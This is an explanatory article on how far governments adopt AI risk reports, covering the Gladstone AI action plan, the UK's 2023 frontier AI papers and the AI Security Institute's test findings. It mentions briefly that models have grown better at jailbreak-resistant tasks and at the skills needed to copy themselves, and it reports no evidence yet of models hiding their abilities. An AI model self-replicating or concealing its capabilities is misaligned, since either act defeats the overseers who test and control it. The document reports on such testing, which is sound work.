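# The official standing of government AI risk reports: commissioned, convened and endorsed

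## What kinds of AI risk report bear a government's name?

Governments publish, fund and host many reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some set out what a government has decided to do. For others, a government has supplied money, or a secretariat and a web page, without agreeing to any particular statement. A report's official standing is the degree to which a government has adopted its statements as government positions. Standing does not measure quality, and even a careful study can have almost none.

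"A government report says" can refer to at least five kinds of document, and people who quote them often confuse one kind with another without meaning to mislead. The Australian government's industry department, for instance, has a web page for the *International AI safety report 2026*. The page credits the text to independent experts, but anyone who follows a link to a government address could easily miss that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the misuse of openly released AI models, introduces the same report as the product of a collaboration of more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries. That fairly describes who took part, but a hurried reader may think that 30 countries agreed with the findings, and taking part does not by itself mean that a country agreed.

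### Five kinds of document

A policy position states what a government holds or intends, and is issued in the government's own name with the necessary clearance. The British white paper on AI regulation of March 2023 is one example. The UK government later wrote in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that the white paper had "set out our pro-innovation approach", using "our" to claim the approach as its own.

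Officials sometimes write papers that their government declines to treat as policy. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, carried a notice that it "does not represent government policy".

The UK also runs a research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models and publishes the results. Its staff found, for example, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. Technical findings like this from a state institute describe what a model did in a test but leave open how the government should respond.

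Governments order or pay for commissioned reports, but people outside government write them. One such report on AI risk is the 2024 Gladstone AI action plan, which a private company wrote under contract to the US State Department. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* was also commissioned, though it is about growth rather than risk. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a public research agency, led work on the plan, which makes 50 recommendations to the government. Ministers answered the same day, 13 January 2025, in a separate document, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

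In a convened report, one or more governments start and support the work, while independent experts control the text. The main AI example is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the writers had "full discretion over its content".

There is no sharp line between commissioning and convening. The UK commissioned both the interim edition of the same series, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), and the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), according to their web pages. The series still merits a separate name because its mandate came from some 30 nations at Bletchley Park, and because the arrangement gave the experts control of the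 text. A government that hires a contractor may or may not give up that control, and the word "commissioned" covers both cases.

### How GOV.UK sorts its publications

The UK government does some of this sorting in public. On GOV.UK, its central website, a label above each document's title shows its type, which staff choose from a fixed list. *Publications*, a guidance page for people who upload documents, gives the rules. Three of the types matter for AI risk reports.

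| GOV.UK label | What the guidance reserves it for | AI documents that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy paper | "Publications that explain the government's position on something" | UK government response to Clifford's plan |
| Independent report | "Reports commissioned by the government but written by non-government organisations" | Clifford's plan; the 2025 International AI Safety Report |
| Research and analysis | Analyses, evaluations, research reports and surveys, whether the government conducted them, commissioned them or had no part in them | The 2023 discussion paper; the 2024 interim international report |

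The label "Research and analysis" therefore does not show a report's official standing. It can apply to documents written by civil servants, by contractors or by academics with no tie to the government. Both examples in the table carry it, though the discussion paper is the government's own work and outside experts wrote the interim international report. The international series changed labels between May 2024 and January 2025, although it kept the same chair and the same kind of advisory panel. It has since moved to its own website, where GOV.UK's labels do not apply.

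The label "Independent report" looks firmer, since under the guidance staff should not use it for anything the government wrote. In practice, it is used more loosely. *Document type*, a technical page about the label, reports that 4,451 pages carry it. Its examples include a monthly air accident bulletin and the 2026 annual report of the Chief Medical Officer, a senior government adviser. The label is therefore decent evidence of outside authorship, but not proof.

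Only the label "policy paper" bears directly on a report's official standing. An older guidance page, *Planning content*, lists details such a paper could include: the outcome the government wants, the actions it is taking and why, and the budget and timescale. A survey of possible dangers that contains no actions or budget would be an unusual policy paper, even if it is labelled as one.

These labels are a limited guide to official standing, because GOV.UK did not design them to grade it. *Publications* gives practical reasons for choosing the correct type. If the type is wrong, users will not find the document, or the site may wrongly put it into "history mode", which marks material from an earlier government.

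The nearest American counterpart covers a single agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the federal measurement and standards body. NIST has a series called Grant/Contract Reports for work it pays outsiders to do. It publishes a report there when the official in charge of the project decides that the report has enough technical merit. NIST's AI frameworks and guidance go into a different series, "NIST AI". The series name therefore gives readers a clue to authorship that the British label "research and analysis" does not, although NIST can later move a contract report into one of its formal series.

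The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002), which cover federal agencies in general, instead advise federally funded researchers to add a notice that the opinions are their own and may differ from the agency's. This helps only readers who open the document and find the notice.

### Four questions to ask of any report

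Since labels go only so far, the rest of this reference asks the same four questions about each document:

1. Who wrote the text?
2. Who had the last word on it?
3. What exactly does the disclaimer deny?
4. Has any later act adopted it?

An agency may pay outsiders to write a report and still keep the right to approve it. Under the Office of Management and Budget's rule, an agency sponsors the distribution of research if it directs the researcher to release the results or can review and approve them beforehand. If the agency only provides funds, and the researcher decides whether to publish the research and what to include, the agency has not sponsored its distribution, even if the agency keeps the intellectual property.

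Crown ownership is poor evidence of who controlled a text. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is marked "Crown owned", but its writers had full discretion. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by Clifford, carries Crown copyright, a foreword by the Secretary of State and a command paper number, which means that a minister formally presented it to Parliament. It is still labelled an "independent report". The foreword is good evidence that a minister welcomed the plan, but the government's position on each of the 50 recommendations appears only in its response.

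A disclaimer is a notice, in or beside a report, that specifies whose views the report does not represent. Disclaimers differ in what they rule out. The British discussion paper's notice concerns policy, so officials may well have believed every factual claim in the paper. Bengio and colleagues use a broader form: their report "does not necessarily represent the views" of the chair, of any individual contributor or of the supporting governments. The word "necessarily" leaves room for any of them to agree. The Federal Highway Administration's *Guide to Producing Successful Communications Products* provides a third kind. Its standard text for a sponsored document is that the Department of Transportation distributes it "in the interest of information exchange" and that the US government "assumes no liability for its contents or use". This matters legally but gives little indication of whether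 the department agrees with the document.

Adoption is a later act, such as a formal response, a ministerial decision or a law, that turns a report's content into policy. Endorsement is a government's explicit approval of a report's text or findings, which it can give without acting on them. Adoption also tends to be partial. A year after Clifford's plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report stated that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The claim that "the government adopted the report" is therefore clearer when it specifies which parts.

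### Three kinds of authority

People usually cite a government report for its authority, which can be scientific, political or legal. Scientific authority is reason to believe a claim. Political authority is evidence that a government supports the claim. Legal authority is the power to bind someone or to have legal effect.

A report's scientific authority can far exceed its political authority. Suppose a transport ministry pays a university team to test whether an AI model can help an untrained person disable railway signals. The team runs a careful experiment, finds that the model helps a good deal, and publishes its data. Two other laboratories get the same result. The ministry posts the report with a notice that the views are the authors' own. The finding has considerable scientific authority, but its only political authority comes from somebody in the ministry having thought the question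 worth paying for, and railway operators can lawfully ignore it.

A year later the minister tells parliament that the government accepts the finding. This gives the finding political authority but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. If the ministry then makes a regulation requiring operators to protect their signals against this kind of attack, the regulation has legal force, and the report may matter in court as the reason for it. Operators would have had to obey the same regulation even if the minister had based it on a hunch instead of science.

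Who wrote a text and who could change it matter a great deal in deciding whether to believe it. The disclaimer matters mostly for the text's political authority, and adoption matters mostly for its political and legal authority. Answering these four questions does not replace examining the evidence.

### Why AI developers cite government reports

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among the most important readers of these reports. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, including the revenues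 of affiliated companies.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* traces the practice to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of this was voluntary, but California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

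Frameworks are based on threat models, which are explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, and by what steps. A threat model has to be more specific than "AI could help terrorists". It could begin by describing a small group with some laboratory training, the step at which such groups usually fail, and the help from an AI model that would get them past it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's list of the ingredients: actors, attack pathways, "model capability bottlenecks" and types of harm. The threat models common among large developers involve biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the automation of AI research. The choice of threat models matters because a company tests for the dangers on its list and may never look for others.

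A company that picks its own threat models has an interest in the result, so it needs to show that the list also draws on outside sources. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes its priorities to "commissioned research reports", domain experts, forecasters, public research and talks with other companies. The company presumably commissioned those reports itself, so it matters who paid for them. The same study gave a framework only 50% for third-party validation of its risk models, partly because the developer wrote that it "expects" independent validation and gave no details. A government report is a convenient answer to that sort of criticism because it is public, somebody other than the company issued it, and its name sounds neutral.

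Senate Bill 53 adds to the incentive to cite government reports by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. A risk report is not a standard, so citing one would not by itself meet this requirement. But a company that must already show its links to official documents has good reason to list such reports too, and its list will often include a policy paper, a contractor's study and a convened scientific review without distinguishing between them.

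## Did the US State Department endorse the Gladstone AI action plan?

The State Department did not endorse the action plan. It commissioned and paid for the report, but according to a notice on the first page, the views in it are not the department's. A department official repeated this to CNN the week the report came out. Some headlines understandably gave a different impression, since the government had funded the report and serving officials had been interviewed for it, but the government did not say that it agreed with the report.

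### How the report came about

Gladstone AI, then a four-person company, gives government employees technical briefings on AI. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing US officials in 2021. The brothers say many officials agreed that the risks were significant but told them that another team or department was responsible. In late 2021, as TIME reported in *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, they found a more receptive audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022, after further briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

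Accounts of the starting date differ by a month, though this doesn't affect the report's standing. Gladstone's description, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, dates the commission to October 2022, and VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* also says work began that month. TIME gives November, as does GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris. Some people are probably counting from the invitation to bid and others from the contract.

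The Harris brothers wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Over thirteen months they spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, security experts, and staff at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team also ran workshops where weapons experts from across the US government tried to find faults in its analysis and recommendations. Some officials therefore helped to test the argument, but this does not mean they agreed with the final report.

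The result was Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* (2024), whose subtitle begins "An Action Plan". Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the department on 26 February 2024 and released it publicly on 11 March. Beall, who had left the company by then, launched a political action committee the same day, Americans for AI Safety, which aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of the year. This doesn't discredit the report, but one of its authors was campaigning for AI legislation, whereas the department was only a client.

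### What the report claims and proposes

Harris and colleagues describe two main dangers. People could use advanced AI as a weapon, for example to design a biological or cyber attack, or developers could lose control of a system too capable to contain. They argue that competition between companies makes both dangers worse, because a company that stops to improve its safety or security risks falling behind. The most widely quoted phrase, "extinction-level threat to the human species", describes the worst case and is not a forecast.

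Gladstone asked experts at the leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. According to Egan's CNN story *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned in the report that they were informal and probably biased. In *On the Gladstone Report*, a mostly sympathetic review, Mowshowitz (2024) accepted most of the report's account but thought it would fail to convince an informed sceptic.

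The proposals come in stages. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, and control the supply chain for AI chips, partly through export controls. Meanwhile, the government would train officials, plan for emergencies, and pay for safety research. Congress would later create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development, and make people civilly and criminally liable for harm caused by AI. In the last stage, countries would agree to safeguards by treaty and set up a new agency to check that they keep to them.

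The most drastic proposal is to limit the computing power used to train models. Above one threshold, a company would need the regulator's permission to train a model, and above a higher one, training would be illegal. To choose the thresholds, the regulator would consider "breakout timelines", or how long it would take someone starting from scratch to train a system as good as the current best. In a worked example, the goal is to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. The report also recommends that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model, with prison as a possible penalty.

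Several readers mistook the report's example thresholds for proposals. One of the report's team replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", and Mowshowitz conceded that he had missed this. Harris and colleagues also admit in their summary that "some of our recommendations may be flawed" and ask experts to vet them, as a contractor might when the client has yet to make a decision.

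### What the disclaimer denies

The notice on the report's first page says that the report was "produced for review by" the State Department, that its contents are "the responsibility of the authors", and that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of" the department or the US government.

The first part makes the department the report's intended reader, but doesn't establish whether the department could approve or change the text before publication. Under the Office of Management and Budget's rule, the department would have sponsored the report's distribution if it had the power to approve the text. The contract would show whether it had that power. Gladstone released the report itself and announced it with a video on its own website.

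The third part is blunter than the equivalent notice in the International AI Safety Report because it lacks the word "necessarily". It is more sensibly read as barring anyone from attributing the document's opinions to the department, whatever individual officials think of them. Read literally, it would mean that the department rejected every opinion in the document, even the uncontroversial ones. Federal agencies use such notices to prevent a contractor's opinions from being mistaken for official findings. This notice is also broader than the one on the British discussion paper, which concerned only policy, because it covers Gladstone's assessment of the danger as well as its proposed remedies.

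The notice was already in the text that Gladstone delivered for review, so it does not show what the department concluded after reading it. After publication, a department official stressed to Egan that the report did not represent the government's views, and said the department had commissioned it as part of its constant assessment of how AI fits with its goal of protecting US interests. In the same story, a White House spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, but she did not mention Gladstone's proposals in her quoted remarks. The department did not answer several requests for comment from TIME.

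### What the commission shows

Ordering a report is evidence of what a client wants to know. The bureau wanted a study to inform a decision about AI, and would have needed it less if it had already made up its mind. The contract also came from a single bureau, so it is very weak evidence of what the rest of the department thought, let alone the White House or Congress.

I think the commission is only modest evidence of the bureau's own views. The bureau had heard Gladstone's briefings before it invited bids, so it must have had a fair idea of the firm's opinions, and agencies sometimes hire consultants to tell them what they already believe. This suggests that some officials in the bureau probably took the danger seriously by late 2022. It can't show that they supported a ban on large training runs, because Gladstone had not yet done the work that led to that proposal.

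The commission also helped the report through access. Jeremie Harris told Egan that his team had an "unprecedented level of access" to people in government and industry. Good access can improve a report's evidence, and so its scientific authority, but not its political authority. However, outsiders cannot check what people said in private.

### How "commissioned" dropped out of the headlines

The most prominent early coverage was careful about the report's status. TIME's headline attributed the warning to a "Government-Commissioned Report" and CNN's to a "State Dept.-commissioned report". Other outlets were less careful. The political site Hot Air used the headline *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024), although it correctly explained in its first sentence that the government commissioned the study from Gladstone. TweakTown, a technology site, began with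 "a new report commissioned by the US State Department" but a few lines later called it "the US State Department report". The story's web address contains the words "US government warns".

A headline that omits "commissioned" makes the department appear to be the author, and one that also omits "report" makes the government itself seem to be issuing the warning. The writers at Hot Air and TweakTown clearly knew who had written the document, since their opening sentences mention the commission. They made the error in their headlines, where space was short, which is unfortunate because many people read only the headline.

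A reader who made both this mistake and the one about thresholds would believe that the US government wanted to outlaw models larger than GPT-4, when in fact a contractor had used that level as an example.

Even a careful reader like Mowshowitz calls the report both "government-commissioned" and "government-backed". The government funded the report, but "backed" also suggests agreement. He adds that the form of a government-backed report might help newcomers take the argument seriously. He may well be right, but they would then be crediting the argument with an endorsement that the government had expressly withheld.

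### The department's own advisers

A few months earlier, the State Department had received a separate AI report from the International Security Advisory Board, a body much closer to the department than Gladstone AI. The board is a standing committee set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on how agencies take advice from committees. Under its State Department charter, it advises the Secretary of State on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament.

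The board's 68-page report, dated October 2023, looked at what AI means for those subjects. It found that AI could improve the detection of hostile nuclear programmes but was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". The department released the report on 16 November. The headline of Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) ended with "State report warns", but the article correctly credits an advisory board.

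Calling this a "State report" is more understandable than calling Gladstone's plan one, because the board exists by law to advise the Secretary of State. But this report also carried a notice that its views were not official policy, and the Secretary is free to reject the board's recommendations. Both reports raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. That might make the concerns more credible, to the extent that the reports relied on different evidence, but it does not make them the government's position, since both reports carried disclaimers.

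### An action plan that did state policy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a similar name to Gladstone's plan but little else in common with it. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order states a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives three officials 180 days to submit a plan for achieving it.

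Those officials were the president's science adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser, Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State. Their names appear under the plan's introduction, which promises "clear policy goals for near-term execution by the Federal government". Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, describes months of research and writing across the federal government in a post also called *America's AI Action Plan*. The head of the State Department therefore put his name to this plan, not to Gladstone AI's.

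In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio praised the president for "commissioning this AI Action Plan". A president can commission work from his own staff, so the word "commissioning" does not prove that outsiders wrote a document.

A policy position is still not a law. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan's main items are proposals, limited to what federal agencies have the power to do. The president put some of them into effect with three executive orders, signed to coincide with the plan's launch. In January 2026, his science adviser told a House committee that the White House was coordinating the rest across government, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Nobody took comparable steps to carry out Gladstone's plan.

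### Did any Gladstone recommendation become policy?

Gladstone's boldest proposals have made little progress. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told TIME in 2024 that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold of computing power. US policy at the time used such thresholds to decide which developers faced extra monitoring and transparency rules, not to ban training runs. California's Senate Bill 53 later used computing power in a similar way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the strictest approaches to regulating AI have failed to win support, while more moderate ones have become law.

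Federal policy on open models has gone in the opposite direction. Gladstone wanted the government to consider banning the release of powerful models' weights. Under the White House plan, developers decide whether to release weights, and the government should create "a supportive environment for open models".

Both plans also include tighter export controls, better preparation for AI incidents and more research into making AI systems reliable. Each of these overlaps has a more ordinary explanation than the government taking Gladstone's advice.

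The United States already restricted exports of AI chips when Gladstone wrote its report, which called for tighter restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved substantially in that direction with the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of proposed rules on access to computing power around the world. President Trump then rescinded it, as a researcher recounts in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated copy of the White House plan from the think tank CNAS. The White House plan still calls for stronger enforcement and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Export controls were under discussion throughout this period, so Gladstone and US officials could easily have favoured them independently.

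Gladstone and the White House proposed overlapping research for different reasons. Gladstone wanted more safety research because companies might lose control of their systems. The White House plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the Pentagon's research agency to lead work on understanding and controlling AI models, mainly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. CSET traces many of the plan's recommendations to a public request for information that drew more than 10,000 responses, so the White House also had plenty of other advice to draw on.

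Showing adoption requires something more specific than resemblance, such as a decision that cites the report or an official reply to its recommendations. British ministers replied to Clifford's plan one recommendation at a time. The State Department has published nothing similar for Gladstone's plan.

The report may still have influenced the bureau less visibly. The bureau had ordered it to help with a narrow question, whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and could have added AI without telling anyone outside government. TIME asked about the outcome and received no reply. If the bureau did add AI, it may have accepted Gladstone's conclusion that AI deserves this kind of attention without endorsing any of the laws Gladstone wanted Congress to pass.

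## Can a government disown a report its own officials wrote?

A government can disown such a report, but only to the extent that its disclaimer covers. The State Department could easily distance itself from the Gladstone plan because a private company wrote it. This was harder for the UK government, which in October 2023 published papers on the risks of frontier AI that its own departments had produced. It attached notices to most of them denying that they were policy, but ministers later told Parliament that the papers were "our assessment". Both statements can be true, since a government can endorse an account of the facts without committing itself to any response. But the two statements don't fit together perfectly, and anyone who suspects ministers of endorsing and disowning the papers at once can point to some awkward wording.

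### The papers and their disclaimers

The papers came out a week before the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes them as one report in three parts.

The main discussion paper covers what frontier models could do in 2023, how they might improve, and the dangers of misuse, social harm and loss of control. It lists no authors, but the UK government later credited it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who went on to chair the International AI Safety Report. At the front of the paper, the government thanked them and explained that they "only provided comments for consideration", so the paper did not represent their views. On the paper's web page, however, the government calls them "leading minds" and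 leaves out that caveat, so a visitor could easily suppose that they agreed with the paper.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers near-term dangers and has no named author. It draws partly on intelligence assessments and is written like one. It uses the phrase "we assess", and a scale at the end gives each word for likelihood a range of probabilities. It says generative AI is "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on that scale means a chance of 25% to 35%.

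The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which looks at the longer term. Its staff worked on the paper from April to September 2023, with contributions from more than 50 experts, and sketched five scenarios for AI in 2030. In February 2024 the government promised to publish a full report on the scenarios "shortly". According to the web page's list of changes, a scenarios report was added as Annex C on 28 April 2025, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in office.

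| Paper | Who produced it | Notice about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main discussion paper | DSIT | "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) |
| Annex A, future risks | Government Office for Science | "Not a statement of government policy" |
| Annex B, generative AI to 2025 | Not stated | None of its own |
| Annex C, scenarios for 2030 | Government Office for Science, going by the February 2024 promise | In the promise: "will not be a statement of government policy" |

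The government announced the disclaimer for the scenarios report more than a year before the report appeared, so the disclaimer can't have been a reaction to how readers received the scenarios. Officials probably routinely attach this wording to a whole class of documents.

Annex B sounds the most like an official judgement, but it is the only paper without its own disclaimer. The web page has a general disclaimer that "this discussion paper" does not represent government policy. That probably covers the annexes too, since the press release calls the whole publication a discussion paper, but nobody said so explicitly.

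### What ministers said about the papers

In the press release, the government announced that it "officially publishes" the report, and Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the UK the first country "to formally summarise the risks presented by this powerful technology".

This is weaker than it sounds. "Officially" describes the act of publishing, and a government can officially publish things it disagrees with, as when it releases consultation responses. A person can also summarise evidence without accepting all of it. Donelan did assume that the technology presents risks, but hardly anyone at the summit would have denied that.

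She went further on 6 February 2024 in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). This response to the consultation on the government's AI white paper was a command paper, CP 1019, which she presented to Parliament. She wrote in the foreword that the UK government had been the first anywhere to "formally publish our assessment" of what advanced AI could do and the dangers it posed, and in the next sentence she credited reports by DSIT and the Government Office for Science. A written statement to the House of Commons on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), repeated the claim in almost the same words.

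The body of the command paper contains better evidence than the phrase "our assessment", which could be read as little more than a boast about being first. That phrase comes from a ministerial foreword, and governments tend to word forewords less carefully. In the body, the UK government wrote that its discussion paper "showed these trends are likely to continue", meaning the accelerating pace of AI development. People use "showed" for findings they accept, and the government could have written "suggested" or "argued" if it had wanted to avoid endorsing the finding. Instead, it relied on the finding as a premise in a document that states policy.

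### Do the disclaimer and "our assessment" conflict?

The answer depends on what "policy position" means in the disclaimer. If the phrase covers anything a government officially holds, including its beliefs about facts, ministers cannot call the paper the government's assessment without contradicting the disclaimer. If it covers only what a government intends to do or wants others to do, they can.

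The wording favours the narrower sense. In a single sentence, the notice denies that the paper represents "a policy position of HMG" or "the views of the expert review panel". The drafters used the word "views" for the experts but not for the government. If they had wanted to deny that the government believed the paper's contents, they could have written that it represented the views of neither.

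The Government Office for Science also gave a reason for its own notice. Its staff wrote "Nor is this a policy paper" and explained that the paper "does not set out policy responses". That reason concerns what the paper leaves out and has no bearing on whether the government accepts what is in it.

CP 1019 supports the same conclusion, because the government both claimed and disclaimed this body of work within a few pages. It wrote "our assessment" in the foreword, and gave notice in a footnote to the executive summary that the scenarios report would not be government policy. The drafters probably saw no conflict between the two, though it's possible that nobody noticed, since different people often draft different parts of a long document.

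The command paper also set out government decisions, which the discussion paper did not. In it the government announced over £100 million for AI innovation and regulation, argued for binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models, and undertook to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". A later government could reverse any of these decisions without disputing any fact in the discussion paper. The forecast about automated hacking could also turn out wrong without anyone having broken a promise.

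British officials were familiar with this division of labour. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has an assessment team that combines classified intelligence with public sources to provide "independent key judgements that inform policy decision making". Ministers can accept the team's judgement that a threat is growing and still decide to spend money on something else.

There is also a real case that the government cannot disown the discussion paper, because although the paper is officially not policy, its introduction argues for something the government wanted. It states, "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed." A belief about what is needed is very close to a policy, and the next sentence, "This report explains why", makes defending that belief the purpose of the paper. A little further on, the paper says it discusses the risks "in order to galvanize action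 to mitigate them".

The government's aims also affected what the paper covered. The paper "focuses on evidence for risks", although it acknowledges that some experts thought some of the risks overstated. It covers only highly capable general-purpose models, using a definition made for the summit. The government was about to host a summit on frontier AI, so it had an obvious interest in a paper showing that the subject deserved a summit. A critic could fairly conclude that the facts and the policy were never separate, and that the disclaimer mainly allowed ministers to take credit for the paper without having to answer for it.

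This is a good reason to read the paper's emphasis with some care, but it doesn't make the disclaimer false. Every assessment begins with somebody deciding what to assess, and an intelligence agency that studies a threat because ministers are worried about it can still report its findings honestly.

The sentence about research is harder to explain away, because a general notice at the front of a document can't sensibly cancel a specific sentence that attributes a belief to the government. It is best to treat that sentence as an exception and quote it as the government's view. The UK government's plans for acting on it are in a separate document, the *AI Safety Institute* overview, which does have the GOV.UK label "policy paper".

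Another objection is that the discussion paper was too tentative to be anyone's assessment, but an assessment can be tentative, and ministers are free to endorse a paper after it comes out, whatever its standing at publication. The paper is, in its own words, "by no means conclusive" and meant as "the start of a conversation", and the Government Office for Science hoped that readers would "challenge our conclusions". Four months later ministers were describing the same work as a formal national assessment, which made it sound more settled than it was.

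### How much did ministers make their own?

"Our assessment" refers to the reports as a whole, so it is weak evidence that ministers agreed with any particular line. Much of the text also describes disagreement among experts. On the most controversial question, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". Accepting this passage means accepting that the question is open. Someone who quotes only the first half as proof that the UK government considers AI an existential threat misreads both the paper and its official standing.

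The same paper gives expert estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence that range from 2025 to 2070 to never. No government could believe all of these at once, so ministers can have accepted only that experts gave these answers.

Annex B is different because its writers mostly give their own judgements. They expected generative AI to "increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats" by 2025, and thought open-source models "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones in that time. It is fair to report these forecasts as the UK government's assessment in 2023, but not as UK policy, provided that the date is included, because the period they covered has ended. A court would apply a separate legal test to decide whether any of these papers counted as government policy.

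### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

AISI's test results are the more common kind of official finding today. AISI, which also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, is part of the UK government, so its researchers are officials too. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments could develop effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better. The institute was to build the evidence for that policy.

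The AI Safety Institute does not certify models. According to a summary by techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, the institute intended its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as stamps marking a system "safe" or "unsafe". The institute is not a regulator, and developers still decide whether to release their models. It described the evaluation of advanced AI as "a nascent and fast-developing field of science" in its own account of its methods, which is a sensible reason not to certify models.

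The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. Unlike the 2023 papers, it names its authors, a long list of the institute's staff (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025). On software tasks that would take a human expert an hour, the best models' success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

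The report's notes for readers describe the limits of the evidence. D'Cruz and colleagues warn that the report "should not be read as a forecast", that controlled tests may not reflect real-world performance, and that they did not set out to compare particular models or developers. They name no models in their results, so no company can cite the report as approval of its product.

The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced that "the UK has set out" an evidence-based view of what advanced AI can do, and also that the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". The same combination appeared in 2023, but it was split between documents and the disclaimer was harder to understand. The government's separate *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers to "government-led testing"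 and an "authoritative picture", so there is little doubt that the government accepts the results as its own.

In one respect the government claimed less than it had in 2023. CP 1019 called the earlier papers an assessment of "capabilities and risks", but the 2025 press release says the new report is not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". A developer could cite the new report as evidence of what models did in AISI's tests, but would need other evidence to show how likely people are to be harmed.

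The press release is also more cheerful than the report, mostly because it paraphrases loosely. D'Cruz and colleagues compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak (get past its safeguards) for certain kinds of malicious request. They also found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. The press release includes both facts but calls the first a "40-fold improvement" between model generations and adds that "huge strides are being made". On loss of control, the report says there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities. The press release makes the broader claim that no models "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

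Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". That is a claim about the government that none of AISI's tests could have measured. It is harder to tell whether Jade Leung, the other person quoted, was speaking for the institute or as a government adviser, because she is the institute's chief technology officer and helped write the report, but is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

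### CAISI and the Commerce Secretary

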